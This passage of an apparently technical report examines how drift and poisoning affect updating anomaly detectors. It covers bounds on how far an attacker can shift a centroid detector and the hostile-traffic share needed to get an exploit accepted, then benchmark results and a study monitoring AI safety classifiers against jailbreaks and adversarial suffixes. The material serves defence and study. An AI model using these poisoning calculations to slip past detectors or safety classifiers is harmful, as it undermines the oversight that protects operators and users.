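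Imitation can also be imperfect. Suppose last month's requests were 60 percent small, 30 percent medium and 10 percent large, and the current figures are 54, 27 and 19. At most 90 percent of current traffic can still follow last month's distribution, because that much would already account for all the small and medium requests. At least 10 percent must therefore come from something new. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) explains when this minimum is the true share. Without assumptions about the new component, its share is not identifiable. It could be 20 percent if the new component also includes some small and medium requests. The minimum is the true share if no portion of the new component follows the old distribution, a condition called irreducibility. This condition holds if normal traffic includes at least one kind of request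 that the new source never sends.

An attacker who cannot imitate normal traffic may satisfy this condition, and the operators can then measure the size of the attack. But the calculation measures how much traffic is new, so photo uploads from honest customers would produce the same figures. It also assumes that the old traffic has not drifted.

### A detector with a moving centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can move the reference of one simple updating detector. The detector represents each item as a point and flags items more than a fixed radius r from the centre of the normal data. The initial centre comes from clean data, and the detector then learns from every item it accepts and ignores those it flags. The attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add items but not change stored ones. The attacker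 tries to move the centre until the detector accepts a particular hostile item that was originally outside the radius.

In the first case, the attacker supplies all the traffic. If the detector started with n items and never forgets any, i hostile items can move the centre by at most r · ln(1 + i/n). The effort therefore grows exponentially with the distance, a result that goes back to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. If the detector instead keeps a moving average with a fixed memory of n items, the displacement is r · i/n. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly the following numbers of items:

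| Displacement of the centre | Detector that never forgets | Detector with fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The detector that never discards old data is safer because it hardly adapts. After a million requests, one more can move its centre by at most a millionth of the radius, whether that request is malicious or legitimate.

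Changing which item the detector removes does not prevent the attack. If it removes a random item, the displacement grows at the same linear rate on average, and removing the oldest is about as easy to exploit. Kloft and Laskov expected better results from removing the stored item closest to the new one, which keeps the stored items diverse. In simulations of this rule, the displacement still grew linearly, and faster when the data had more features.

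### Why a capped share limits the displacement

The outlook improves greatly if honest traffic keeps arriving. Suppose the detector keeps a moving average with a memory of m items, so each accepted item moves the centre by 1/m of the distance between them. Let D be the distance the centre has already moved toward the attacker's target. A hostile item can lie at most r ahead of the centre, or the detector would reject it, so it moves the centre by at most r/m. Honest items still average at the original centre, so each pulls the centre back by D/m on average. If a share s of accepted items is hostile, the expected movement per item is at most

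[s·r − (1 − s)·D] / m.

This is zero when

D = s·r / (1 − s).

The displacement settles at about 5 percent of the radius for s = 5 percent, and at 25 percent for s = 20 percent. These values are also Kloft and Laskov's bounds on the expected displacement. Kloft and Laskov prove that random variation around it vanishes as the memory and the number of items grow.

The memory m does not appear in the limit, so a longer memory slows the attack without reducing its final effect. With a memory of 100,000 and a hostile share of 5 percent, the centre covers 95 percent of the distance to its limit in about 315,000 requests, or less than four hours at the gateway. Continuing the attack after that can move the centre only the remaining 5 percent. The gateway rule that accepted anything up to a quarter larger than the previous day's largest request had no such bound. Ordinary requests did not pull its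 threshold back, so an attacker could keep raising it with one hostile request a day.

The theorem assumes that the honest average stays fixed. If it moves slowly, the same balance puts the centre about s·r/(1 − s) beyond the new honest average, apart from the lag of any moving reference. Operators cannot tell from the centre how much of its movement attackers caused, but they can calculate an upper bound. If the centre has moved by half a radius and attackers send at most 5 percent of the accepted items, the attack accounts for at most about a tenth of the movement.

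### When honest items are rejected

The derivation also requires the detector to accept the honest items. As the centre moves, honest items on the far side can fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the hostile share of accepted items rises.

For example, suppose honest requests are 11 or 29 kilobytes with equal probability, the centre starts at 20 kilobytes with a radius of 10, and the memory is long enough to make random variation negligible. If 5 percent of the traffic is hostile, the centre settles at 20.5 kilobytes. If 10 percent is hostile, the formula gives 21.1, but once the centre reaches 21 the detector starts to reject the 11-kilobyte requests. The remaining honest requests, all 29 kilobytes, then also pull the centre upward. It settles at about 31.2 kilobytes, roughly twenty times as far from its starting point as with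 5 percent hostile traffic, and the detector accepts a 40-kilobyte exploit.

In this example, the detector wrongly rejects half of all honest requests once the centre passes 21 kilobytes, which the operators could notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the share of honest items the detector may reject. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. If s is now the hostile share of all arriving items, and honest data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement is at most

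r · [s + α(1 − s)] / [(1 − s)(1 − α)].

The factor 1 − α in the denominator accounts for the rejected honest items, which exert no pull, and the term α(1 − s) accounts for the bias among the honest items that remain. With s = 5 percent and α = 0.5 percent, the limit is 5.8 percent of the radius, compared with 5.3 percent if the detector rejects no honest items.

If the cap is too low, the detector hardly ever updates, and if it is too high, an attack can succeed before the cap takes effect. Operators also need to know which rejected items are honest. Kloft and Laskov measured the rate on a separate set of normal requests, and suggested holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable. Harmless drift can also trigger the cap, which stops the detector from learning just when it needs to adapt, as in the earlier example of the overnight photo uploads.

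In the journal version of their paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) tested the bounds on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of exploit from a security-testing toolkit. The exploits lay 6 to 18 percent of a radius outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control 5.5 percent of the traffic to get the nearest exploit accepted and 15.2 percent for the farthest. In simulations, the attack with the nearest exploit failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent, while the one with the farthest failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent. The simulations drew normal requests at random from a fixed pool, so they confirm the bounds only for traffic without drift.

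At the gateway, 5.5 percent of traffic is 110,000 requests a day. A site that receives 1,000 requests a day would need to worry about an attacker who sends 55 a day.

For models that learn a series of tasks, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also finds that a defence must be able to assume some limit on the attack. It examines a common family of regularization-based defences and describes a conflict between guaranteeing that the model learns and filtering out attacks. It concludes that defence may be possible only against rare attacks of unlimited size and frequent attacks of limited size.

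### Information that breaks the tie

If drift and attack produce the same inputs, the operators need other data that differ between the two.

A trusted frozen reference is a copy of early, clean data that an attacker cannot alter. Unlike a moving reference, it shows how far the stream has moved in total. It can also reveal that someone has poisoned the working reference, because the attacker can change that reference but not the frozen one. Shinohara and colleagues designed a controller that starts with only protected sensor records. Once new measurements are varied enough, it uses them to reconstruct the correct values for part of the unprotected records. This works if the protected sensors reveal the full state of the system and the new measurements are clean. However, a frozen reference cannot show who caused a change. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*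 (2024) notes that without samples of the contaminating data, detecting contamination reduces to testing whether two samples differ.

Labeling a random sample of requests reveals changes that don't show in the inputs, such as thieves replacing honest users of the export function. Random selection matters because an attacker could otherwise avoid the requests that staff are likely to check. If 5 percent of requests are hostile, 59 labels give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 is hostile, the same chance requires about 30,000 labels.

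Labels for one kind of request can sometimes be enough to work out the old component's share of all traffic. In the earlier example, small requests fell from 60 to 54 percent of the traffic. If staff find that eight out of nine small requests come from the old component, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* gives that component's share as 8/9 × 54/60, or 80 percent. Labels are less useful against poisoning, because a 20-kilobyte request sent only to shift the detector's centre may be harmless in itself, and a reviewer would label it harmless.

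Knowing the source of each item helps distinguish drift from an attack, because the two can produce the same requests from different senders. Suppose large requests rise from 5 to 10 percent of traffic. If new phones are the cause, the increase should appear across many long-standing accounts as their owners upgrade. If 300 accounts opened last month send all the additional requests, an attack is more likely, although a new corporate customer could produce the same pattern. An attacker with thousands of hijacked accounts could also imitate the upgrades. For sensors, it helps to know how the readings should be related. If one pressure gauge reads 10 percent higher than another, an engineer who knows that they measure the same pipe can rule out that both readings are correct.

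Limiting each source's share of the training data makes the assumption behind the displacement bound more realistic, although it does not identify the attacker. Suppose the gateway learns from at most 20 requests per account per day, and this excludes few honest requests. An attacker would then need 5,500 accounts to send the 110,000 hostile requests a day needed for the nearest exploit. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guarantees for learning algorithms that update after every item, even if the attacker watches the algorithm and adapts. It assumes that each item is hostile with a fixed probability, so the guarantee fails if attackers can open enough accounts to raise the hostile share above that probability.

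Knowing the cause of a drift helps because it lets operators predict what should change, when and by how much. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) mentions causal graphs, which record which variables influence which others, as one kind of extra information that makes monitoring feasible. A release note can help in a similar way at the gateway. If the developers expect a new client program to send 30 percent of requests and 40 percent arrive in its format, the release does not explain the extra 10 percentage points. But Korycki and Krawczyk point out that attackers can inject hostile drift while genuine drift is under way. If hostile requests use the new format and its total share stays near 30 percent, checking traffic against the release note will not reveal them.

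## Benchmark experiments on updating and fixed detectors

In the StrAD benchmark, which Parrino and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, detectors that stopped learning after their first batch did much better on real data than detectors that kept learning. The expectation was that continued learning would help a detector find more anomalies when normal data drift.

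### The StrAD benchmark

StrAD uses 200 time series from 17 datasets, with 20 series for tuning and 180 for evaluation. Each series has multiple channels, from two in one set of heart recordings to 248 in recordings of human activity. Other series come from servers, spacecraft, water plants and card payments. Each series starts with a training batch, which may contain unlabelled anomalies. Then 19 fixed and 10 updating detectors score the new items without receiving any labels. The fixed detectors range from nearest-neighbour distances and isolation forests to neural networks that forecast the next values or reconstruct the latest ones. The updating detectors include half-space trees, the random cut forest and MemStream.

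The benchmark measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall, so a detector that scores items at random gets roughly the share of anomalies in the data. When anomalies are rare, AUC-PR is much stricter than the AUC used in earlier sections. If 40 of 10,000 items are anomalies and 100 normal items score higher than all of them, the AUC is 0.99, because each anomaly outranks 99 percent of the normal items. The AUC-PR is 0.16, because an operator working down the list goes through 100 false alarms before reaching the first anomaly.

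Parrino and colleagues also shortened the training batch to see whether the fixed detectors owed their lead to plentiful training data. They did this on the 142 series with at least 1,000 training items, and averaged the AUC-PR over all methods of each kind:

| Training data used | Fixed detectors | Updating detectors | Lead of fixed detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
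| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

The fixed detectors scored only 4 percent lower with half the training data. The updating detectors scored slightly higher with less initial training, which accounted for more than half of the narrowing in the gap between the two groups.

An average depends on which methods are included, but fixed detectors also generally ranked higher individually. Only one updating detector, a nearest-neighbour method with a sliding window called SWKNN, made the top half, and seven of the bottom ten were updating detectors. The best fixed detector, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that forecasts the next values, was significantly better than SWKNN. In every field of application, the best fixed detectors did at least as well as the best updating ones.

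### Why the fixed detectors led

Parrino and colleagues mainly blame the design of updating detectors, most of which look for point anomalies, whereas many real anomalies are sequences, such as an irregular heartbeat made up of ordinary voltages. To check this explanation, they compared the four best updating detectors with the four best fixed ones on series that contain only point anomalies, and found no significant difference among the eight. However, this test used fewer series, which makes real differences harder to detect, so it does not show that the two kinds are equally good.

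Their second explanation is model capacity. Updating detectors have to update with little computation, so most keep simple counts or distances, while several of the fixed detectors are neural networks that can learn how a pattern unfolds over time.

Contamination could produce the same results. The tuned version of SWKNN has a window of 64 items, so a longer anomaly fills the whole window and its later part looks normal. A single odd point can hardly do this, which would explain why updating detectors do better on point anomalies. Parrino and colleagues observed a similar effect when they gave the non-updating methods the entire series instead of only the opening batch. Nearest-neighbour methods did worse, because similar anomalies made each other look ordinary. Isolation forests did better, because the entire series represented the data more fully.

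The tuning may also have limited the performance of some updating detectors. For the random cut forest, StrAD's search allowed windows of at most eight readings and chose eight. Guha and colleagues used 48 for taxi data, and a longer window might have done better. For MemStream, the search chose the smallest available memory, 32 codes, and the strictest limit on learning, 0.001. Updating with that limit had not improved MemStream's results on KDDCUP99. The effect of the limit depends on the scale of the data, but StrAD's MemStream may have updated very little. Each updating detector also had to use the same settings for all the evaluation series.

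### The drift subset

Updating has no obvious benefit where nothing drifts, so Parrino and colleagues built a subset of series with strong drift, called TSB-drift. They cut each series into batches as long as its training batch and compared every pair of batches, one channel at a time. For each pair they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖A) + ½D(Q‖A), with A = ½(P + Q),

where P and Q are histograms of the two batches and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no values in common. A sensor that reads "low" 90 percent of the time in one batch and 10 percent in another would score 0.53. With natural logarithms it would score 0.37.

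For each pair of batches, they kept only the channel with the largest divergence. They then ranked the series by the highest value, then by the average, and took the top 75, although their counts by dataset add up to 73. On artificial series, the procedure found all four kinds of drift they planted: continuous change, sudden change points, periodic change and random walks. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.4 produced a score of only about 0.3, below the 0.65 that the selected series reach.

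The other series are therefore not free of drift. A fourfold increase in noise changes the distribution and can cause many false alarms. A series in the subset may have drifted in only a few of its channels. In the drifting water-treatment data, 2 percent of the channels drifted, and in the card payments 3 percent did. This may barely affect a detector that combines all channels. The procedure also misses changes in how channels relate to each other, because it examines each channel separately.

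Updating detectors lost less accuracy on this subset than fixed ones. Even half-space trees, the least robust of the updating group, lost less than seven of the fixed detectors. When the four best detectors of each kind were compared, the fixed detectors' lead almost disappeared on series with change points, periodic drift or random walks. On series with continuous drift, their lead was half as large as it was without drift. Fixed detectors still achieved the large majority of the highest scores in the subset.

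Slow, continuous drift favoured detectors that never adapt, which is surprising. Parrino and colleagues suggest that a neural network can learn the shape of a pattern and still recognise it after the level has moved. But their measure of resilience compares different series, and all 44 series in two of the heart-recording datasets fall outside the drift subset, so some of the drop in scores may reflect harder data rather than drift. Detectors that already score low also cannot drop as far.

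### Speed

The CNN was the slowest of the detectors that offered the best accuracy for their speed, but it still scored about 770 items a second. That is fast enough for heart monitors and for many vibration sensors, which take 500 to 800 readings a second, and for the gateway's average of 23 requests a second, but far too slow to inspect every packet on a fast fibre link. Two updating detectors, SDOstream and LEAP, were among the best choices where speed matters more than accuracy. Parrino and colleagues ran the fixed detectors in Python but several of the updating ones in Java or C++, which explains some of the speed differences.

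Running times varied about ten times as much for updating detectors as for fixed ones, and slightly more than that under drift. An operator with a strict time limit per item has to plan for slow updates as well as the average running time.

### When every label arrives

Less than a year earlier, Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025) had obtained the opposite result in *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*. They studied network traffic from connected devices such as sensors and cameras, taken from three public datasets. Each simulated stream had four phases. Each phase mixed harmless traffic with one type of attack, and the attack type and source dataset changed at every phase. They ran six such sequences five times each.

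A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from the first phase and then stayed fixed. Three updating classifiers started with no training, classified each item, and then learned from its correct label. One was an adaptive random forest, which uses ADWIN to detect drift and replaces trees that perform badly. The table gives each program's average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the volume of traffic it could process.

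| Classifier | Learns during the stream | F1 | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 0.638 | 4 |
| Adaptive random forest | Yes | 0.988 | 11 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | Yes | 0.909 | 17 |
| Naive Bayes | Yes | 0.832 | 34 |

The adaptive forest's performance dropped after each change and then recovered, but the fixed forest's did not recover. The fixed forest's average F1 was no better than the roughly 0.63 that a program would get by flagging everything, since nearly half of the traffic in these streams is hostile.

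The labels account for much of the difference from StrAD. A classifier trained to recognise password guessing won't necessarily recognise a flood of web requests, whereas an adaptive forest that receives the correct answer after each item soon has hundreds of examples of the new attack. Carnier and colleagues call the immediate labels idealistic. They describe their results for the updating classifiers as an upper bound and those for the forest that is never retrained as a lower bound. If one request in 100,000 at the gateway is hostile, collecting 100 examples of attacks takes five days, even if staff immediately label all two million requests each day.

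The size of the drift also matters. When Carnier and colleagues built a stream from a single dataset, the fixed forest performed well on attacks absent from its training data. They attribute this to the uniformity of such datasets, which come from test networks with few devices and repetitive traffic, so they alternated datasets to make the streams more varied. But each of these mixed streams switches to another laboratory's network three times, replacing every device at once, which rarely happens in a real network. In ordinary use, a fixed forest would probably score between 0.638 and its result on the unmixed data.

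### Constructed drift without labels

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Streaming Anomaly Detection*, also constructed their drift but gave the detectors no labels. Two of their 76 streams were synthetic. They made the other 74 from real classification datasets by sending all the items of one class before moving on to the next. In the numerical datasets, they turned 2 percent of the items into anomalies by giving half of each one's features values outside the normal range.

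On these streams, the type of drift hardly affected most of the nine updating detectors tested, but the type of anomaly affected them a great deal. A global anomaly lies far from all the data, while a local anomaly is unusual only compared with the data near it. At the gateway, a 12-kilobyte login request would be a local anomaly if logins normally take one or two kilobytes but photo uploads are much larger. In one synthetic stream, a segment with global anomalies preceded one with local anomalies, and each began with a sudden drift. From the first segment to the second, the AUC of half-space trees fell from 0.87 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing, and that of the random cut forest fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

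Cao and colleagues also took four ordinary detectors and rebuilt them continually on a sliding window. On average, all four beat the nine methods designed for streams. However, the comparison favors the rebuilt detectors, because each item was scored by a model of the items before it and by a model of the items after it, and only the lower score counted. This avoids false alarms when drift begins, since the first new items resemble those that follow. A gateway that worked this way would have to hold each request until a whole window of later ones had arrived.

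The three benchmarks differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | Parrino and colleagues | Carnier and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels during the stream | None | All, immediately | None |
| Drift | Natural | Switches between datasets | Mostly switches between classes |
| Anomalies | Points and sequences | Attacks, nearly half of the traffic | Points, about 2% |
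| Fixed detectors | 19, nine of them neural networks | One random forest | None |
| Best results | Fixed detectors | Adaptive forest | Ordinary detectors, continually rebuilt |

Cao and colleagues included no fixed detectors in their benchmark, so it cannot show whether updating helped. Their results do suggest that the quality of the underlying detector matters more than whether it was designed specifically for streams, which agrees with StrAD.

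### The same model with and without updates

StrAD compares existing methods, and the fixed ones differ from the updating ones in much more than whether they update. It never runs the CNN with updates, so it does not show that updating a strong model would fail. Its ten updating methods also exclude SAND, which Boniol, Paparrizos and colleagues (2021) designed to find anomalous sequences in drifting streams, and IDK-S, with which Xu and colleagues nearly matched full retraining.

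A fairer test compares fixed and updating versions of the same model. Tan and colleagues did this with half-space trees and found that updates helped greatly after a sudden change. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the test with an autoencoder on nine collections of sensor and server data, with four update settings and five random starts, for 180 combinations in all. In each, they compared a frozen copy of the network with two updating copies. One learned from items that scored below a preset limit, as an operator without labels might do. The other learned only from items labeled normal in the benchmark. They counted a rise in AUC-PR of more than half a percentage point as a clear gain.

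The copy that chose its own training items made a clear gain in 27 of the 180 combinations. The copy with perfect labels did so in 90, including all of those 27. Only the copy with perfect labels made a clear gain in about a third of the combinations, and in half, neither did. The results varied mostly between datasets, so the amount of evidence is better judged by the nine datasets than by the 180 combinations. With labels, the average gain was 45 percentage points on GECCO, a record of water quality, and 12 on data from a water-treatment plant. It was close to zero on three other datasets. On Daphnet, which contains data from sensors worn by people with Parkinson's disease, updating reduced the AUC-PR by 9 points.

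Detection got worse in 75 of the 180 label-guided runs, even though every run lowered the error on the normal items it learned from, so poor learning does not explain these failures. An update that makes normal items easier to reconstruct can do the same for anomalies. For example, an update might lower the error of a difficult normal item from 3 to 1 and that of an anomaly from 4 to 0.9. The network then reconstructs both better, but it wrongly ranks the normal item as more anomalous. On Daphnet, the scores of anomalies fell substantially along with those of normal items.

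More selective updates may work better. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves an autoencoder frozen and trains small modules at its input and output. It trains them on moderately unusual items and on some flagged items that resemble known false alarms. On the 200-series collection that StrAD uses, CANDI reached an AUC-PR of 0.35. M2N2, which updates a whole autoencoder, reached 0.32, the same as a fixed CNN. An updating detector can therefore match or beat the kind of model that did best in StrAD. But Kim and colleagues did not report how a frozen version of their autoencoder scores on this collection, so the updates may not be the reason CANDI did well.

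Kim and colleagues reported that updating with CANDI improved detection on six series with visible drift. The AUC-PR rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on one server and from 0.72 to 0.78 on the water-treatment data. They had developed the method and tuned its learning rate, and they chose five of the six series because the drift was prominent. When Mao and colleagues tried a similar combination of CANDI's two components on their nine collections, it clearly improved results in only 7 of 45 cases. On one server, about a quarter of the flagged items that CANDI accepted as false alarms and learned from were real anomalies, but accuracy still improved. None of these anomalies was an attempt to exploit the updates.

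### What the scores leave out

Many older datasets are poor tests. *PaAno* (2026) lists faults such as anomalies that look exactly like normal data and series in which the only anomaly comes at the end. The collection behind StrAD corrects some of these faults. Anomalies in constructed streams can be too easy to detect. In most of the streams by Cao and colleagues, half of an anomalous item's features lie outside the normal range, so a simple check of minimum and maximum values would find it.

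For years, researchers used point adjustment, which credits a detector with an entire anomalous sequence if it flags a single item in it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) found that random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 under this rule. Lyu then tested the measures that replaced point adjustment on 250 series. One random attempt did not easily score well on any of them. Under measures based on the ordinary AUC, however, the best of about ten random attempts scored close to the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Under measures based on precision and recall, even the best of 41 attempts mostly did not come close. This supports StrAD's choice of AUC-PR.

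According to *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), there is still no universally accepted evaluation measure. It finds that AUC-PR causes little distortion when anomalies are short and similar in length, but measures that tolerate imprecise boundaries are better for long anomalies. The choice of measure can change how far one detector leads another. Kim and colleagues put CANDI 0.03 ahead of the CNN by AUC-PR, but 0.11 ahead by a version that tolerates imprecise boundaries. Parrino and colleagues rejected such measures because they also tolerate late detection.

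AUC-PR can understate how well an updating detector works because it ranks all the scores in a series together. Suppose normal items score 1 and anomalies score 5 before an update, and 6 and 20 after it. A different threshold for each period would separate them perfectly, but a single ranking places every later normal item above every earlier anomaly. Cao and colleagues call this way of evaluating an updated model "a serious mistake". On one of their synthetic streams, half-space trees had an average AUC of 0.97 within segments and 0.90 over the whole stream. Some of StrAD's gap may come from this effect, but an operator who uses one threshold throughout would have the same problem.

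Ranking metrics can also make fixed detectors look better than they would be in use. If drift raises all scores equally before the evaluation starts, the ranking does not change, but a threshold from the training period may flag everything. Kim and colleagues measured both F1, which depends on the threshold, and AUC-PR, which depends only on the ranking, on the water-treatment data. With a threshold that only 0.5 percent of normal validation items exceeded, the frozen autoencoder had an F1 of 0.29, while the updating methods M2N2 and CANDI reached 0.71 and 0.75. The AUC-PR rose much less, from 0.72 to 0.77 and 0.78. On another series, updating changed the F1 by only 0.001, so the benefit is not universal. Part of it might also come from adjusting the threshold alone, which is simpler than retraining a network.

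None of the main scores in these benchmarks measures detection delay. Suppose an anomaly lasts 1,000 readings, and one detector gives high scores to the first 500 and another to the last 500. If their scores are otherwise the same, they get the same AUC-PR, even though the second raises the alarm 500 readings later. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) finds this fault in many measures. The NAB score was meant to reward early detection, but *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that random scores can inflate it badly.

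## Experiments on window length and detection delay

Experiments on drift detectors, unlike the anomaly benchmarks, measure detection delay. In most of these experiments, the detector monitors a classifier's errors, so it needs the correct label for every item.

### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

DDM (drift detection method), introduced in 2004, compares a classifier's error rate with the lowest rate it has reached so far. It raises an alarm when p + s exceeds p_min + 3·s_min, where p is the error rate and s is its standard deviation. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, adds up the differences between the observed values and their running average, as *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes. It raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point.

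DDM has no window. It computes its error rate over all items since the last reset, so it detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent after 1,000 items, DDM needs about 240 more items to raise an alarm, but if the jump comes after 10,000 items, it needs about 640. ADWIN avoids this by dropping old items once it finds a difference, but its bound makes it slow to detect small changes.

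In their June 2026 evaluation, Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real data sets. They shuffled each data set to remove existing drift, inserted one change per run, and repeated every combination 50 times. They tuned each detector on the other six data sets and ranked the detectors by F1, averaging the ranks over four kinds of change. SEED, which compares blocks of recent errors, had the best average rank under sudden drift, at 3.0, and averaged 3.9 under gradual drift. ADWIN averaged 5.7 under sudden drift and 8.0 under gradual drift, DDM 8.7 and 7.1, and Page–Hinkley 11.9 and 11.0. Most detectors had lower F1 scores under gradual drift, so DDM's better rank there does not mean that it detected gradual drift better than sudden drift.

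These ranks say little about delay, because F1 counts any alarm within the permitted period as correct. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, give delays for an artificial stream with gradual drift. They ran the same detectors on the errors of three classifiers:

| Classifier | Detector | Items between false alarms | Delay in items | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
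| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

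Changing the classifier made DDM's false alarms 170 times as frequent. The delays cover only the drifts that a detector found, so DDM's delay of 358 items on the adaptive tree describes only the easiest fifth of the drifts.

In a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 streams, ADWIN, CUSUM and SEED were among the fastest to detect drift. Page–Hinkley and DDM were slower but raised fewer false alarms. Page–Hinkley's slowness may explain its poor ranks in the June evaluation, where an alarm after the deadline counted as both a missed drift and a false alarm.

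Stricter thresholds don't always solve the problem of false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) reports trying to adjust several detectors so that they raised no false alarms on unchanging streams. DDM still raised some at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold that also made it miss every drift in SEA, a standard artificial stream.

### Cloud workloads

In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) used a neural network to forecast processor, memory, disk and network usage on 301 Alibaba machines. They inserted four kinds of drift into test streams of 301 steps and fed the forecast errors to drift detectors. ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms, and Page–Hinkley raised one per stream.

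ADWIN's threshold explains this result. The planted sudden drift raised the forecast error by only about 5 percent, from an average of about 0.5 to 0.525 after rescaling to values between 0 and 1. Miao and colleagues also limited ADWIN's window to 500 steps. With two halves of 250 steps, the original formula requires a gap of about 0.21 between their average errors, eight times the actual gap. Without the limit, ADWIN would have needed about 24,000 steps on each side of the change to detect it.

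But ADWIN and DDM also never fired on data from Alibaba's containers, where a planted shift raised the average error to about four times its level on the undisturbed data. If the error was near its reference value before the shift, this rise would have pushed the rescaled values close to 1, well past ADWIN's threshold. The set-up may therefore be part of the reason the detectors didn't fire.

Miao and colleagues' detector fires when the average recent error exceeds the average on earlier validation data. It fired 42 times on the machine data with sudden drift, but also 35 times on the same data with no planted drift. Retraining every five steps without a detector gave a slightly lower forecast error. Lengthening the detection window from 10 to 100 steps changed the error by only about 2 percent.

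### Window length in other tests

*The Window Dilemma* (2026) states the usual advice to use short windows for fast drift and longer ones for slow drift. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a single anomaly detector on windows of 100 to 2,000 items. After a drift, the detector took longer to adapt with the longest window than with the shortest, but it ended up more accurate.

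The best window length also depends on what the detector computes. In *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025), a simple average had the shortest delay at every window length, while a method that compared whole distributions was slow with windows of up to 20 items and much faster and steadier from 40. Once a window is long enough to detect a given shift, lengthening it further may help little. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) found hardly any difference in detection between windows of 750 and 1,500 items, although on one data set the longest window made it harder to locate the start of the drift.

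### Four safety classifiers

The most detailed measurements for language models come from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026). Leong monitored the scores of four safety classifiers, where a score is the probability that a prompt is unsafe. The four were DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 with eight billion and ShieldGemma with nine billion.

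Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five sources:

- paraphrase: harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded
- code-switch: prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- compositional: harmful passages inside long, harmless conversations
- temporal: published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards
- adversarial suffix: harmful prompts with a machine-optimised string of text at the end

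The monitor stored the first 100 or 200 scores as a frozen reference and compared them with a sliding window of the same length. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = maxₓ |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores that are at most x. If 95 percent of the reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 60 percent of those in the window are, D is at least 0.35. The statistic responds to any change in the distribution of scores, including a wider spread with the same mean.

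To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for neighbouring windows sharing most of their items, which a textbook significance level would ignore. But the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on only the few largest, so the threshold is imprecise.

Four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window lengths gave 800 runs. Leong counted a detection as valid if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream of harmless prompts. The monitor met this standard in 694 runs, or 86.8 percent. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed shifts. The alarm came before the change in 68 runs, and the monitor raised one on the paired stream in 45. Seven runs had both errors.

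The mean delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. In the 315 pairs of runs that were valid at both lengths, the shorter window was faster by 7.1 items on average, but it had slightly more false alarms overall. The next table gives the mean delay in items for each classifier and shift, with both window lengths combined.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
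|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Code-switch | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Compositional | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Temporal | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

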